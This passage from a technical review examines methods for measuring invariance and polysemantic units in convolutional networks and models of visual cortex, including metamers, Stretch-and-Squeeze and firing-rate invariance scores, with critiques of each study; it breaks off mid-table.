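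Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure whether a channel responds to different forms of one thing or to unrelated things. They reasoned that two forms of one thing should excite the channel through similar channels in the previous layer, and unrelated things through different ones. For each class that the channel helps to recognise, they computed how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to its activation, averaged over photographs of the class. They then took the cosine similarity of the lists of contributions for two classes, and counted the channel as polysemantic if the similarity was below 0.5. Channel 1660 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, which helps to recognise both digital clocks and cauliflowers, only just qualifies, with a similarity of 0.47.

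Hesse and colleagues also split such channels in two by dividing up the incoming connections. For images of the first class, the first new channel gave on average 114% of the original activation and the second gave −9%. For images of the second class, they gave −21% and 125%. An optimised image for the original channel 1660 mixed cauliflower with parts of clocks. The images for the two new channels mostly separated them, although traces of cauliflower remained in the clock picture.

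*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that works without class labels. The method collects the places in images where a unit is most active and lists the contributions from the previous layer at each place. A clustering algorithm sorts these lists into groups and determines how many groups there are. The method then replaces the unit with one subunit per group and divides its incoming weights among them. The divided weights add up to the original ones, so the subunits' outputs add up exactly to the value the original unit computed before any cut-off at zero. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, only approximate the original activations.

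Contributions from the previous layer are good evidence that a unit has two separate causes, but they can't show whether the causes are related. Suppose a unit has inputs from a cat detector and a car detector. A cat might give contributions of (0.9, 0) and a car (0, 0.9), so the cosine similarity is 0. The dog-head detector gives the same numbers if one of its two inputs detects heads facing left and the other detects heads facing right. Clustering the contributions would probably split the detector in two, even though it is clearly invariant to pose. Hesse and colleagues' measure would probably not flag it, but only because photographs of each breed include heads facing both ways, and the average blends them.

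Another approach checks whether the images that excite a unit form one continuous range. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) describes a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex that responded to a round, reddish object. A closed loop of images each produced about 80% of the neuron's strongest response, and the object's hue changed along the loop through nearly the whole colour circle. For a polysemantic unit, one would instead expect separate peaks, with no such path from the cats to the cars.

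Wang and Ponce tested whether the images that strongly activate a unit are all connected, using a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading images. For 60 units in each of six layers, they searched for images that produced a chosen activation but looked as different as possible from the unit's preferred image. Some searches started at the preferred image and others at random points. If the images were all connected, both kinds of search should get equally far from the preferred image. The searches from random points got further in every layer, by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6 in the middle layers and more in later ones. Wang and Ponce concluded that ridges connect many of the peaks in the middle layers and that the peaks in later layers are more isolated.

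A search can also get stuck, which would make connected images look separate. Separate peaks can still be related. When Nguyen and colleagues started a search from a blend of two photographs of the same class, it usually ended at one kind of picture or the other, not a mixture. There may be no convincing image halfway between a cinema's seats and its front door, even though both are parts of a cinema.

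Neither a unit's connections nor the shape of its response settles whether it responds to one thing or several, so someone also has to judge whether the things are related. In a classifier the labels help, since dogs facing left and right share a label, and cats and cars do not. But labels don't help with a neuron that Nguyen and colleagues found in a fully connected layer. Its visualisation looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver, and the 15 images that activated it most also included whales and sharks. It may respond to four unrelated things, or to one, "something underwater". The researchers tried two other methods of finding what in the images caused the activation, and still couldn't tell.

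### The most varied set at a given activation

Cadena and colleagues designed their search specifically to reveal invariance. It starts with a batch of images x₁ to xₙ, all noise, and changes them together to maximise

L = Σ y(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here y(x) is the unit's activation and P(x) is the probability that PixelCNN++, a network that models photographs, assigns to the image. The last term is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch. The weight α sets how natural the images have to look, and λ sets how different they have to be from each other. Each image is the same size as the receptive field, so the unit is a single neuron, not a whole channel.

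The search measures how different two images are by the straight-line distance between their activations in the convolutional layer before the neuron's own. Unlike a Gram matrix, these activations record where each feature occurs, so a shifted pattern counts as different. A difference that the previous layer already ignores does not increase this distance. The search therefore looks mainly for invariance that the neuron itself adds, and it can miss invariance that comes from earlier layers.

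Cadena and colleagues explain why they used the minimum distance and not the average. For a cell that fits the energy model, they argue, the average would be highest with half the images at one phase and half at the opposite phase, so the set would contain only two different pictures. This can be checked with six images. Gabor patches of different phases lie on a circle, and on a circle of radius 1 the distances are:

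| Arrangement of the six phases | Mean squared distance | Mean distance | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 2.4 | 1.49 | 1 |
| Two clusters of three | 2.4 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Five evenly spaced, one of them twice | 2.33 | 1.44 | 0 |

Their argument is wrong in detail, because even spacing gives the same mean squared distance as the two clusters and a larger mean distance. The minimum distance is still a better choice than either average, because it always falls to zero when two images coincide, while the averages may hardly change.

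The minimum distance depends on the number of images. It is 0.52 for twelve evenly spaced phases and 1 for six, although the cell is equally invariant in both cases. Minimum distances are therefore comparable only between batches of the same size.

To choose λ, Cadena and colleagues tried eleven values, from 0.02 to 20.48, each double the one before. For each unit they kept the largest value at which the average activation stayed above a threshold. They first tried this on their simulated complex cell with slightly unequal pooling. With λ = 2, the six images spread evenly over the whole cycle of phases. With λ = 10, the reward for difference was too strong, and some images no longer activated the cell strongly. For a simulated simple cell, the images could not become more different without activating the cell less.

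The threshold for the simulated cell was 80% of the maximum, because the cell's response to the worst phase was known to be about that high. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for a neuron in VGG-19, so Cadena and colleagues chose 90% after looking at the images and at how activation fell as the images became more different. They also chose α by eye, in an exploratory experiment, and kept it at 0.0005 throughout. The threshold applies to the average of the batch, so individual images can fall well below it. For example, five images at 95% and one at 65% average 90%.

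### Invariance in VGG-19

Cadena and colleagues applied the method to one neuron from each channel in several early and middle layers of VGG-19. Most of the neurons were noticeably invariant. For all 256 neurons in conv3_1, the network's fifth convolutional layer, the reward for difference at least doubled the minimum distance between the images while the average activation stayed above 90% of its maximum. The researchers report increases in this distance of up to 100-fold.

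The larger increases are hard to interpret. The axis of Cadena and colleagues' histogram for this layer ends at 25, so a 100-fold increase can't be typical. The increase is also measured against a search that didn't reward differences between images. If two images from that search are nearly identical, the minimum distance starts close to zero, and even a modest final distance is a large multiple of it. A large increase shows that repeated searches without the reward would have missed the variety, but it doesn't measure how much variety there is.

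The comparison with the copy of VGG-19 that had random weights is more informative. Cadena and colleagues scaled the activations and distances so that both equalled 1 in each network when λ was 0. As the images moved apart, activation fell much sooner in the random copy in every layer they studied. They treated both networks the same way, so the choice of 90% can't easily explain the difference, although that choice does affect any statement about *how* invariant a neuron is.

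These results extend to layers in which Nguyen and colleagues saw no facets. VGG-19 neurons as early as the second convolutional layer had visibly varied sets, though the comparison is loose because the networks differ. A facet in Nguyen and colleagues' sense might be a different view or a different object, but the sets in early layers consist of simple patterns, many of which differ only in their colours or in where the stripes fall.

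### Textures and shapes

Cadena and colleagues looked through the sets and noticed two kinds of neuron, which they called texture detectors and shape detectors. One texture detector, in conv3_1, responds to a dark grid on a brighter background. The grid can have any position and orientation and the background can be any colour, but the grid's scale and its own colour matter. One shape detector, in the same layer, responds to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field. The shape has to be there, but its size and colours can vary.

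They had made this division by eye, so they then devised two measurements to test it.

The shift index measures whether a neuron responds strongly to every part of a texture. Cadena and colleagues optimised one image, twice as wide as the receptive field, to maximise the neuron's average activation over all the patches cut from it. The index is this average divided by the neuron's average activation on its varied set of images. For a perfect complex cell it is about 1, because the cell responds equally to stripes at every phase. For a simple cell and a striped texture it is about 0.32, the average of max(0, cos φ) over a full cycle of the phase φ.

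For shape detectors, the wide image did not show the shape. One of these neurons responds to a circular pattern in the top right with rays pointing to the bottom left, but its wide image was a field of slanted edges. Maximising over all patches is much like maximising a whole channel, so optimised images of channels can also fail to show a preference for a shape.

The linear-combination index measures what happens when two images from the varied set are averaged pixel by pixel. A set of six images has 15 pairs. Cadena and colleagues averaged each pair, restored the contrast, and divided the average activation of these blends by that of the original six. For a complex cell, the average of two striped patches with phases φ₁ and φ₂ is

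½[cos(kx − φ₁) + cos(kx − φ₂)] = cos((φ₁ − φ₂)/2) · cos(kx − (φ₁ + φ₂)/2).

Averaging two sets of stripes of the same width gives another set of that width, with a phase halfway between the two. Once its contrast is restored, the average excites the cell fully, unless the two original phases are exactly opposite and the stripes cancel out.

A shape detector could consist of several complex cells in fixed places. Cadena and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects a top-left corner by combining a complex cell for the horizontal edge with one for the vertical edge. Each edge can move a little without lowering the response, and a blend of two such corners is another corner that the unit responds to. Blending two grids at different angles gives a jumbled pattern, so texture detectors should have a low index.

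| Unit | Shift index | Linear-combination index |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated simple cell | about 0.3 | about 1 |
| Simulated complex cell | about 1 | high |
| Texture detectors | high | low |
| Shape detectors | low | high |

The measurements supported the division, but with the two types as ends of a continuous range. In many layers, and especially in the third group of convolutional layers, neurons with a high shift index tended to have a low linear-combination index, although both can be high, as they are in a complex cell. Within the third group, the shift index also tended to be lower in later layers, whereas it would be higher if every kind of invariance increased with depth.

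The simple cell in the top row shows a weakness in the linear-combination index. The images in its varied set are nearly the same, so blending two of them changes little and the index is high, even though the cell is not invariant to anything of interest. A high index is evidence of tolerance only if the images in the set are clearly different.

### ResNet-50 and the visual cortex

Cadena and colleagues also studied ResNet-50, which has skip connections that add a layer's input to its output. They chose early layers with receptive fields about as large as those of the layers they had studied in VGG-19. At 90% of the maximum activation, the sets of images were on average less varied than in VGG-19. Almost no neurons had a texture whose patches resembled their preferred images, and shift indices were much lower. But blends of pairs of images still looked like the originals and excited the neurons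 strongly.

Cadena and colleagues interpret this as tolerance to small deformations but not to shifts. The low shift indices are good evidence that these neurons are less invariant to shifts. The evidence for tolerance to deformations is weaker, because one would also expect less varied sets with a low shift index and a high linear-combination index from neurons that resemble simple cells.

Both networks had learned to classify ImageNet photographs with similar accuracy, so two networks can perform similarly well with quite different invariance in their early layers. This suggests that invariance depends on architecture as well as training. Cadena and colleagues think the difference might explain why VGG works better than newer networks for generating textures. They compared only one network of each type, though, and the two differ in more than their skip connections.

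They also applied the method to a network with three convolutional layers, trained to predict how neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys respond to photographs. The sets matched the two familiar cell types, with phase fixed for simple cells and varying for complex cells. Because the search could have revealed other kinds of variation but didn't, they concluded that these neurons are probably not invariant to any other major feature.

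The search's failure to find other kinds of invariance is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the network can contain only the invariance it has learned from the recordings, and the search rewards only the differences that the network's previous layer registers. Ding and colleagues later used a similar method on the primary visual cortex of mice and found another kind. For many neurons, one part of the receptive field had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain any part of a certain texture. They called this bipartite invariance, which is roughly a shape detector and a texture detector side by side in one receptive field. The result in mice doesn't refute the conclusion about monkeys, but it shows that the two classic types need not be the only ones.

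Ding and colleagues changed the method by measuring distance between pixels instead of activations, and by applying their 85% threshold to each of a neuron's 20 images rather than to the average. Then they showed the images to the mice. Across 500 neurons, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the neuron's preferred image, somewhat less than predicted. Images that differed from the preferred image by the same amount, but in random directions, produced much weaker responses. The neurons therefore tolerated particular changes to the image rather than any small change.

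They also searched more than 41 million patches of natural images for ones that met the 85% requirement. Only 0.006% did, and only 37% of the neurons had more than 20 such patches. These patches looked much like the optimised images but varied less, which suggests that even a very large set of dataset examples can understate a neuron's invariance.

The optimisation still relied on gradients, which can be computed for a model of the neuron but not for the neuron itself. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* presents a later search method that does not use gradients.

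## Pictures that change while the response stays the same

Cadena and colleagues searched for a varied set of images and checked that the unit's activation stayed high. A researcher can also record how part of a network responds to one image, then look for other images that produce the same response. Wei and colleagues did this when they recoloured a photograph without changing the activations in the last pooling layer.

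In much of this work, the response is the whole list of activations in a layer. If a changed image produces the same list, every unit in the layer is invariant to that change. A single unit is usually invariant to many more changes, because its activation can also stay the same when only the other units' activations change.

For example, the filter −1, +1, followed by a cut-off at zero, turns the earlier row of six pixels, 0 0 0 1 1 1, into 0 0 1 0 0. It does the same to 1 ½ 0 1 ½ 0, because the gradual darkening on each side of the edge gives negative values, which the cut-off replaces with zero. Every later layer therefore receives the same input from both rows, even though the first is a plain edge and the second is two fading bands.

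### Rebuilding an image from a layer's code

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, call a layer's list of activations for an image its code. To invert a code, they look for an image x that minimises

R(x) + C · D(x).

D(x) is the distance between the code of x and the code of the original photograph, divided by the length of the original code. R(x) is a regulariser that penalises extreme pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, and C sets the weight given to an accurate match. The search starts from random noise, so its only information about the photograph comes from the code. The deconvnet of Zeiler and Fergus also used the recorded positions of the maxima.

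Mahendran and Vedaldi use the regulariser because they have little interest in how a network behaves on images unlike photographs. When they gradually removed it, fine noise came to dominate the reconstructions. They also showed pairs of reconstructions, made with different amounts of regularisation, to 13 people and asked which was easier to understand. The participants preferred at least some regularisation for every layer tested, and strong regularisation for very deep layers.

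The regulariser also determines which invariances appear. In the six-pixel example, the squared differences between neighbours add up to 1 for the plain edge and 2 for the fading bands. An inversion with this penalty will therefore return the plain edge, although both rows match the layer's code equally well.

Mahendran and Vedaldi recovered the photograph almost exactly from the first few layers of AlexNet and two VGG networks. The later convolutional layers still preserved details of the particular photograph, but with increasing blur. The fully connected layers gave arrangements of parts similar but not identical to those in the photograph. Even the last layer of AlexNet, which has one number for each of 1,000 classes, seemed to preserve some details of the individual animal.

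A single reconstruction shows what information the layer keeps. Mahendran and Vedaldi repeated the search from different random starting images to see what it discards. For a photograph of a spoonbill, a wading bird, the reconstructions from a late convolutional layer of VGG-16 differed slightly in the position of the legs. Those from a fully connected layer contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at different places and sizes. For an abstract painting, the reconstructions had a similar texture, but the corners, edges and colours were in different places each time. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the deepest layers treat a photograph and a scrambled collection of its parts as equivalent.

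The evidence for this conclusion is weaker in the deepest layers, because the match is least exact there. Mahendran and Vedaldi lowered C from 300 in early layers to 1 in the last ones to make the images clearer. They ran 24 searches for each of 24 photographs, and the searches for the same photograph ended with very similar errors except when C = 1. For the deepest layers they therefore relied on a weaker check, whether the network gave the reconstruction the same label as the photograph. When they chose C well, the labels matched in more than 80% of cases for most layers. The scrambled birds are therefore good evidence that scrambling leaves the network's label unchanged, but weaker evidence that it leaves the layer's code unchanged.

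### Model metamers

In the study of colour vision, metamers are mixtures of light that differ physically but look identical to people. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to networks. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a reference photograph, but may otherwise differ from it in any way.

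The procedure resembles inversion without the regulariser. It starts from white noise and takes 24,000 small steps, each reducing the distance between the two lists of activations. Because every later layer computes its output from the matched one, the later layers match too, and the network gives both images the same label. Earlier layers can respond quite differently. Invariance can only grow from one layer to the next, since a later layer can't recover a difference that an earlier one has removed.

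Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it passed two checks. Its activations had to match the photograph's more closely than the activations of randomly paired images matched each other, on three measures, with a million random pairs for comparison. The network also had to put the metamer and the photograph in the same category, out of 16.

The experiment tested whether people could recognise metamers made from 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories. A participant saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons, such as a dog, a chair or a truck. Someone guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Participants in the laboratory identified about 89% of ordinary photographs correctly, and those online did at least as well.

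Twenty-two people recognised metamers from five standard networks less often as the matched layer got deeper, and their accuracy was close to chance for the last layers. Many of the metamers from late layers looked like noise. A test with 21 people found the same pattern for five other networks trained on larger datasets. The pattern also held for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on images with altered textures to make them rely more on shape.

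### Why it matters that people cannot recognise them

Suppose people can recognise the dog in a photograph but cannot say what the photograph's metamer shows. If their visual systems discarded the same information as the network, the difference between the two images would be lost before recognition, and they would give the same answer for both. Some difference between the images therefore affects human recognition, although the network is invariant to it from the matched layer onwards.

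This argument depends on a close match, because otherwise the remaining differences in activation might explain the different answers. The correlations between the two lists of activations were generally close to 1, and how closely they matched did not predict which metamers people could recognise.

Recognisable metamers don't prove that a network has any invariance. If a network passed its input on unchanged, its metamers would be perfectly recognisable because each would be a copy of the photograph, but the network would have no invariance. Metamers of early layers are easy to recognise partly because those layers discard little of the input.

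Feather and colleagues also gave each network's metamers to the other networks, which mislabelled most of those from late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of many networks, other networks usually misclassified the metamers that people found hard to recognise. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of the invariances are peculiar to one network. If classifying photographs required them, other networks trained for the same task should share them.

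People might have peculiar invariances of their own, which nobody can test because making a metamer requires access to the activations. Feather and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the gap, because changes to a network's training or architecture can make its metamers much more recognisable.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training was the most effective of these changes in the image experiments. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often in a way people can't see, to make a network mislabel it. Adversarial training generates such images throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly.

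In two experiments with 20 people each, one on versions of ResNet-50 and one on versions of AlexNet, adversarial training made metamers from deep layers more recognisable in every comparison. The effect was large, with a partial eta squared above 0.85. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation a factor accounts for once other factors are set aside. Training with random alterations of the same size did not have this effect. The metamers from deep layers were still harder to recognise than photographs, and having only 16 options made them seem easier to recognise than they were.

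Resistance to adversarial examples doesn't seem to be what makes metamers recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted the attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (the rank correlation was 0.31). Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally resistant, but metamers from one were much easier to recognise. That version blurs its feature maps before discarding positions, a change that other researchers had proposed to make networks less sensitive to small shifts.

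Feather and colleagues also tested whether a regulariser could close the gap. They made metamers for a standard AlexNet with penalties like those of Mahendran and Vedaldi, and showed them to 20 people. Recognition improved, but less than with adversarial training. The regularised images also tended to match the photograph's activations less well. So a regulariser makes a network's invariances look more like those of human vision without changing the network, and inversions and preferred images made with one probably make the resemblance look closer than it is.

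### Stretch-and-Squeeze

A metamer search doesn't try to move away from the photograph. It stops wherever the activations match, which could be close to the original, and it has to match a whole layer. Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method presented in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, looks for the most different image that keeps a single unit's activation the same. It has two objectives:

stretch: maximise ‖a(x) − a(x*)‖;

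squeeze: minimise |u(x) − u(x*)|.

Here x* is the reference image, usually the unit's preferred image, and u is the unit's activation. The list a(x) describes the image at some earlier stage of the network, either as pixels or as the activations of a layer in between.

The search is evolutionary, meaning that it tries many images, keeps the better ones and makes new ones that resemble them:

1. Draw 50 random lists of 4,096 numbers. A generator network turns each list into a realistic image.
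2. Run the images through the network being studied and compute the two objectives for each.
3. Rank the images, and use the best 30% to decide where to draw the next 50 lists.
4. Repeat for up to 500 rounds. Stop early if at least 90% of the images excite the unit as much as the strongest of 1.2 million photographs does.

The ranking does not require deciding how much extra distance makes up for a given loss of activation. Suppose image A is 250 units from the reference and loses 30% of the activation, B is 200 units away and loses 20%, and C is 180 units away and loses 35%. C is closer to the reference and loses more activation than either A or B, so it ranks last. A is more distant than B but loses more activation, so each is better in one respect. In such cases the method first places the image whose activation is closer to the reference's, and the order is B, A, C.

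No step uses gradients, so the method could in principle work on living neurons. An experimenter would record from only some of the neurons in a brain area, so the researchers also tried stretching a random sample of 100 of the roughly 200,000 neurons in one layer of ResNet-50. The images were similar to those from the whole layer. They have not yet tried the method on an animal.

### How much response the images keep

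The main tests used 77 readout units (class outputs such as "cup") in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. With stretching at the pixels and ten searches per unit, the resulting images were an average distance of 271 from the reference. The largest possible distance, between an all-black and an all-white image, is 388, and two photographs from the same class are about 143 apart. The stretched images reduced the unit's activation by an average of 34%, which *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* describes as a minor drop.

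This is a large loss by the standards of earlier studies, since an average of 66% would fail both Cadena and colleagues' threshold of 90% and Ding and colleagues' threshold of 85%. But the reference in this experiment was an optimised image, which can excite a unit far more than any photograph. Most of the new images activated the unit more strongly than 99.9% of photographs did. It is therefore fair to say that the unit responds strongly to all the new images, but not that its response stays the same.

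Part of the loss comes from the stopping rule, which ends the search once the activation matches the best photograph's, even if the preferred image's activation is much higher. On this network, 63% of the searches that stretched the pixels hit the limit of 500 rounds before reaching that level, with activations averaging 85% of the best photograph's.

The researchers also reversed the objectives, searching for images that stayed close to the reference but changed the activation as much as possible. At a distance of only 72, these images reduced the activation by 111%, to below zero. A much larger change in a direction to which the unit is less sensitive reduced the activation by only a third, so distance alone is a poor predictor of how a unit will respond.

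### Brightness, texture and pose

The researchers stretched the image at three depths. Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Stretching a middle layer mainly changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer changed the pose of the object or the number of objects.

The choice of distance probably explains much of this. A dark pixel gets furthest from its original value by becoming white, so a search that maximises pixel distance will tend to reverse light and dark wherever the unit allows it. If the middle layer already ignores some of these changes, they add little to the distance measured in that layer, and the search has to change something else. The three kinds of image therefore depend on the distance measure as well as the unit. A unit may tolerate changes of pose even if maximising pixel distance never produces one.

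The researchers named the three kinds by eye, and *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* calls the names approximate. Stretching the pixels, for example, also changed the size of objects. As a more objective check, the researchers trained a classifier to tell from an image which depth they had stretched. It was right over 80% of the time for the adversarially trained network and nearly always for the standard one, compared with 33% for guessing. This confirms that the three groups differ, but not that "texture" or "pose" is the right word for the difference.

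For one output, the chickadee (a small bird), the researchers made 500 images at each depth and estimated the number of independent ways the images varied. The estimates were between 10 and 30, and the middle layer gave the most variety. A description of one or two words therefore leaves out a good deal.

They also applied the method to 50 units in each of two hidden layers. The new images kept the part of the preferred image needed for the unit's response and removed much of the rest, which may make them easier to interpret than a preferred image alone.

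### Recognition at different depths

To test whether people share these invariances, the researchers used a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to make new images from photographs in 12 categories. They showed 25 people images for 50 milliseconds each, followed by noise, and asked them to choose among the 12 categories, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

People recognised the adversarially trained network's images more often than the standard network's. For the adversarially trained network, recognition was best after stretching the pixels and worst after stretching the deep layer. For the standard network, stretching the deep layer gave the most recognisable images, and the other two did not differ significantly. The gap between the networks was therefore smallest at the deep layer. Preferred images would not have revealed this, since people recognised those of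 the adversarially trained network about as well as photographs.

The researchers gave the same task to other networks and repeated it with metamers. The table shows how often six standard networks chose the right category:

| Stage matched or stretched | Metamers, standard network | Stretched images, standard network | Metamers, adversarially trained network | Stretched images, adversarially trained network |
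|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 99.9% | 40% | 99.8% | 84% |
| Middle layer | 94% | 48% | 99.7% | 72% |
| Deep layer | 31% | 78% | 99.4% | 72% |

The two methods give opposite trends for the standard network. A metamer has to stay close to the photograph at the chosen stage, which for pixels means copying it. A stretched image has to be as far from the photograph as possible at that stage. Neither trend alone shows how human-like the network's invariances are at a given depth.

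In this comparison, the standard network's metamers were poor matches at the deep layer, which casts some doubt on the 31%. They were on average 357 units from their photographs at that layer, while two photographs of the same class were 385 apart.

The decline for adversarially trained networks is also less general than the results from people suggest. Other adversarially trained networks got 94%, 86% and 89% right on the same task at the three depths. For a ResNet-50 trained against a different kind of attack, which limits the change to each pixel instead of the total change, similarly trained networks did consistently well or improved with depth.

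### Whether the search is unbiased

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* calls the method unbiased, which is true in the sense that nobody has to decide in advance to test rotation or a change of colour, for example. But every image comes from the generator, which the researchers describe as "a powerful prior over the distribution of possible images".

The generator makes the 150,528 values of an image from 4,096 numbers, so it cannot produce most images, including most kinds of noise. The researchers noticed that the images for the standard ResNet-50 lacked the fine patterns usually found in its preferred images, and attributed this to the generator. When Feather and colleagues searched without this restriction, metamers from the late layers of standard networks often looked like noise, so these networks have invariances that Stretch-and-Squeeze could hardly find.

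The standard network's deep images may be fairly recognisable because the generator tends to produce recognisable images, not because people share the network's invariances. The researchers used the same generator for both networks, so it can't explain why they differ, but it could affect how much they differ at each depth. Repeating the searches with other generators would show how large this effect is. The researchers chose this generator because they expected newer, more realistic ones to restrict the images even more.

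### What recognition measures

When participants pick a category for an image, their accuracy shows how well a network's invariances agree with human vision, but not whether anyone has described those invariances correctly. Suppose a researcher looks at the deep-layer images for the cup output and writes "cups from any viewpoint". If every participant chooses "cup", the images do look like cups, but the description would still be wrong if the output responded weakly to cups seen from below.

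A correct description can also apply to images that people would not group together. In the six-pixel example, the rows that share a code are those that jump from 0 to 1 between the third and fourth pixels and never get brighter anywhere else. This describes the invariance exactly, even though it covers both a plain edge and two fading bands, which look different.

Recognition is also a fairly lenient standard of agreement, because two images can be clearly different and both look like dogs. Feather and colleagues chose it deliberately, since people can notice differences that have nothing to do with recognising objects. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, use a stricter standard, which is whether people can tell two images apart. They alter a photograph in directions taken from the activations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and adjust the size of the change after each answer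 to find where people begin to notice it. People were less sensitive to changes based on features from an early layer than to changes based on later ones. Kamao and colleagues take this to suggest that the network agrees less well with human vision in its early layers, the opposite of what metamers suggest. The two results are compatible, because the metamer experiments test recognition and *MAME* tests whether people notice a difference.

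### Metamers for several networks at once

If many invariances are peculiar to one network, matching the activations of several networks at once should remove them, because a change that leaves one network's activations the same will alter another's. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their search takes ten steps towards matching one network, then ten towards matching the next, cycling through the set for 40,000 steps. They used a set of four convolutional networks, a set of four vision transformers, and sets of adversarially trained networks of each type.

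They measured recognition with about 25 other networks. Metamers from late layers of the convolutional sets remained recognisable, whether or not the networks had adversarial training. Average recognition for late layers was 42%, compared with less than 20% in most of their earlier experiments. Metamers from the adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks often misclassified them.

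The results support the idea that shared invariances are easier to recognise, with some reservations. Lukas and colleagues made the single-network convolutional metamers with VGG-19, which was not in the set of four, so the comparison changes which networks were used as well as how many. Average recognition for early layers was only 48%, although metamers of early layers are normally close to copies of the photograph. The search may therefore not have matched several networks well at once. Lukas and colleagues also describe the convolutional metamers as more human-like, but they based this on other networks and automatic measures of image quality, and did not test people.

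Ensemble metamers are less useful for studying any one network, because they leave out the invariances that only that network has.

### Invariance in models of the visual cortex

In models of the brain, researchers have mostly looked for invariance in single neurons. Ding and colleagues did this for the mouse, using the search for varied images described earlier. According to *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Baroni and colleagues (2023) and Bashiri and colleagues (2025) instead used a compositional pattern-producing network, a small network that computes each pixel's value from its coordinates. They used it on digital twins of neurons in the macaque primary visual cortex to map families of images that vary in one or two ways. For a complex cell, one number that sets the phase of the stripes would be enough to describe the family. The searches recovered invariances that earlier studies had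 found.

A continuous family of images is easier to interpret than a few separate ones because it shows how one image turns into another. But a family with only one or two dimensions can't show all the variation in a neuron's images if they vary along more dimensions than that. This may matter little in the primary visual cortex, where the known invariances are simple, but it would matter a great deal for a unit like the chickadee output.

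## Measuring invariance with chosen transformations

A researcher can also choose a transformation, such as a shift, rotation or resizing, apply it to an image and record its effect on the activation. Zeiler and Fergus did this for whole layers. The researcher already knows what varies, so nobody has to work it out by looking at a picture.

### Firing rates near a neuron's best images

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, designed an invariance score for single neurons. A neuron "fires" if its activation exceeds a threshold, which they set separately for each neuron so that it fires for 1% of random images. They then took the images that activated the neuron most, transformed each one by various amounts, and counted how often the neuron still fired. In symbols, f(x) is 1 if the neuron fires for image x and 0 if it doesn't, Z is the set of images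 that activate it most, and T(z) is the set of transformed versions of image z. The score S is the ratio of two firing rates:

global rate: G = average of f(x) over random images;

local rate: L = average over z in Z of [the share of T(z) for which the neuron fires];

S = L / G.

When G is 0.01, a neuron that fires for every transformed version scores 100, and one that fires for them only as often as for random images scores 1. Dividing by G prevents an always-active neuron from scoring well.

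The simple cell and the cell with unequal pooling have the same preferred image, but the score can distinguish them. Suppose 1% of random images give each cell a response above 0.7, and the transformed versions are stripes at twelve phases, 30° apart. The simple cell's response exceeds 0.7 at only three phases (−30°, 0° and 30°), so L is 0.25 and S is 25. The other cell's response stays at or above 0.8 at every phase, so L is 1 and S is 100.

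The result depends on which images count as random, because they set the threshold. If the threshold were 0.85, the simple cell would still score 25, but the other cell would score 75, since its responses at 150°, 180° and 210° are between 0.8 and 0.83.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran two kinds of test. In one, they varied the phase or orientation of computer-drawn stripes. In the other, they filmed outdoor scenes at 60 frames a second and took the same patch up to five frames earlier and later. The videos showed shifts, rotations in the plane of the picture, and rotations in depth, which are difficult to produce artificially. Across 378 small networks, scores for the shifting videos correlated with those for the phase of stripes. Scores on the two rotation tests were less closely correlated, probably because the researchers had rotated the camera by hand, which added other movements.

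They expected invariance to increase with depth. In stacked autoencoders, which are not convolutional, it did so only slightly. They retrained the best network of each depth 100 times, and the increase was statistically unmistakable but small. Deeper networks were a little less invariant to shifts and more invariant to both kinds of rotation. In a two-layer convolutional network trained without labels, the increase was much larger:

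| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of stripes | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Orientation of stripes | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, shifts | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, rotation in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

Part of this increase may come from the size of the receptive fields, which were 11 pixels wide in layer 1 and 31 in layer 2. A shift of five pixels moves a pattern across nearly half of the smaller field but only a sixth of the larger one.

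### Predicting how a layer will change

A layer that isn't invariant to a transformation may still change predictably when the image is transformed. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, tested this on the five convolutional layers of AlexNet. For each layer and each transformation, they looked for a single linear map that undoes the transformation's effect on the activations of any image. The map moves each activation to its new position and then mixes the channels. They trained it so that the rest of the network, given the corrected activations, would label the images correctly.

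AlexNet mislabelled 43% of ordinary test photographs and 75% of vertically flipped ones. A map applied after the first layer brought the error on flipped photographs back to 43%, and one applied after the fifth brought it to 51%. For photographs rotated by 90°, the errors with these maps were 44% and 53%. The early layers are therefore close to equivariant to changes absent from AlexNet's training, and the later layers somewhat less so.

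Lenc and Vedaldi then counted the channels that needed no mixing. They treated as many channels as possible as their own best prediction, stopping before the network's performance worsened by more than 5%. The table shows the share of such channels, which they call invariant:

| Layer | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Shrinking to 71% | Rotation by 90° |
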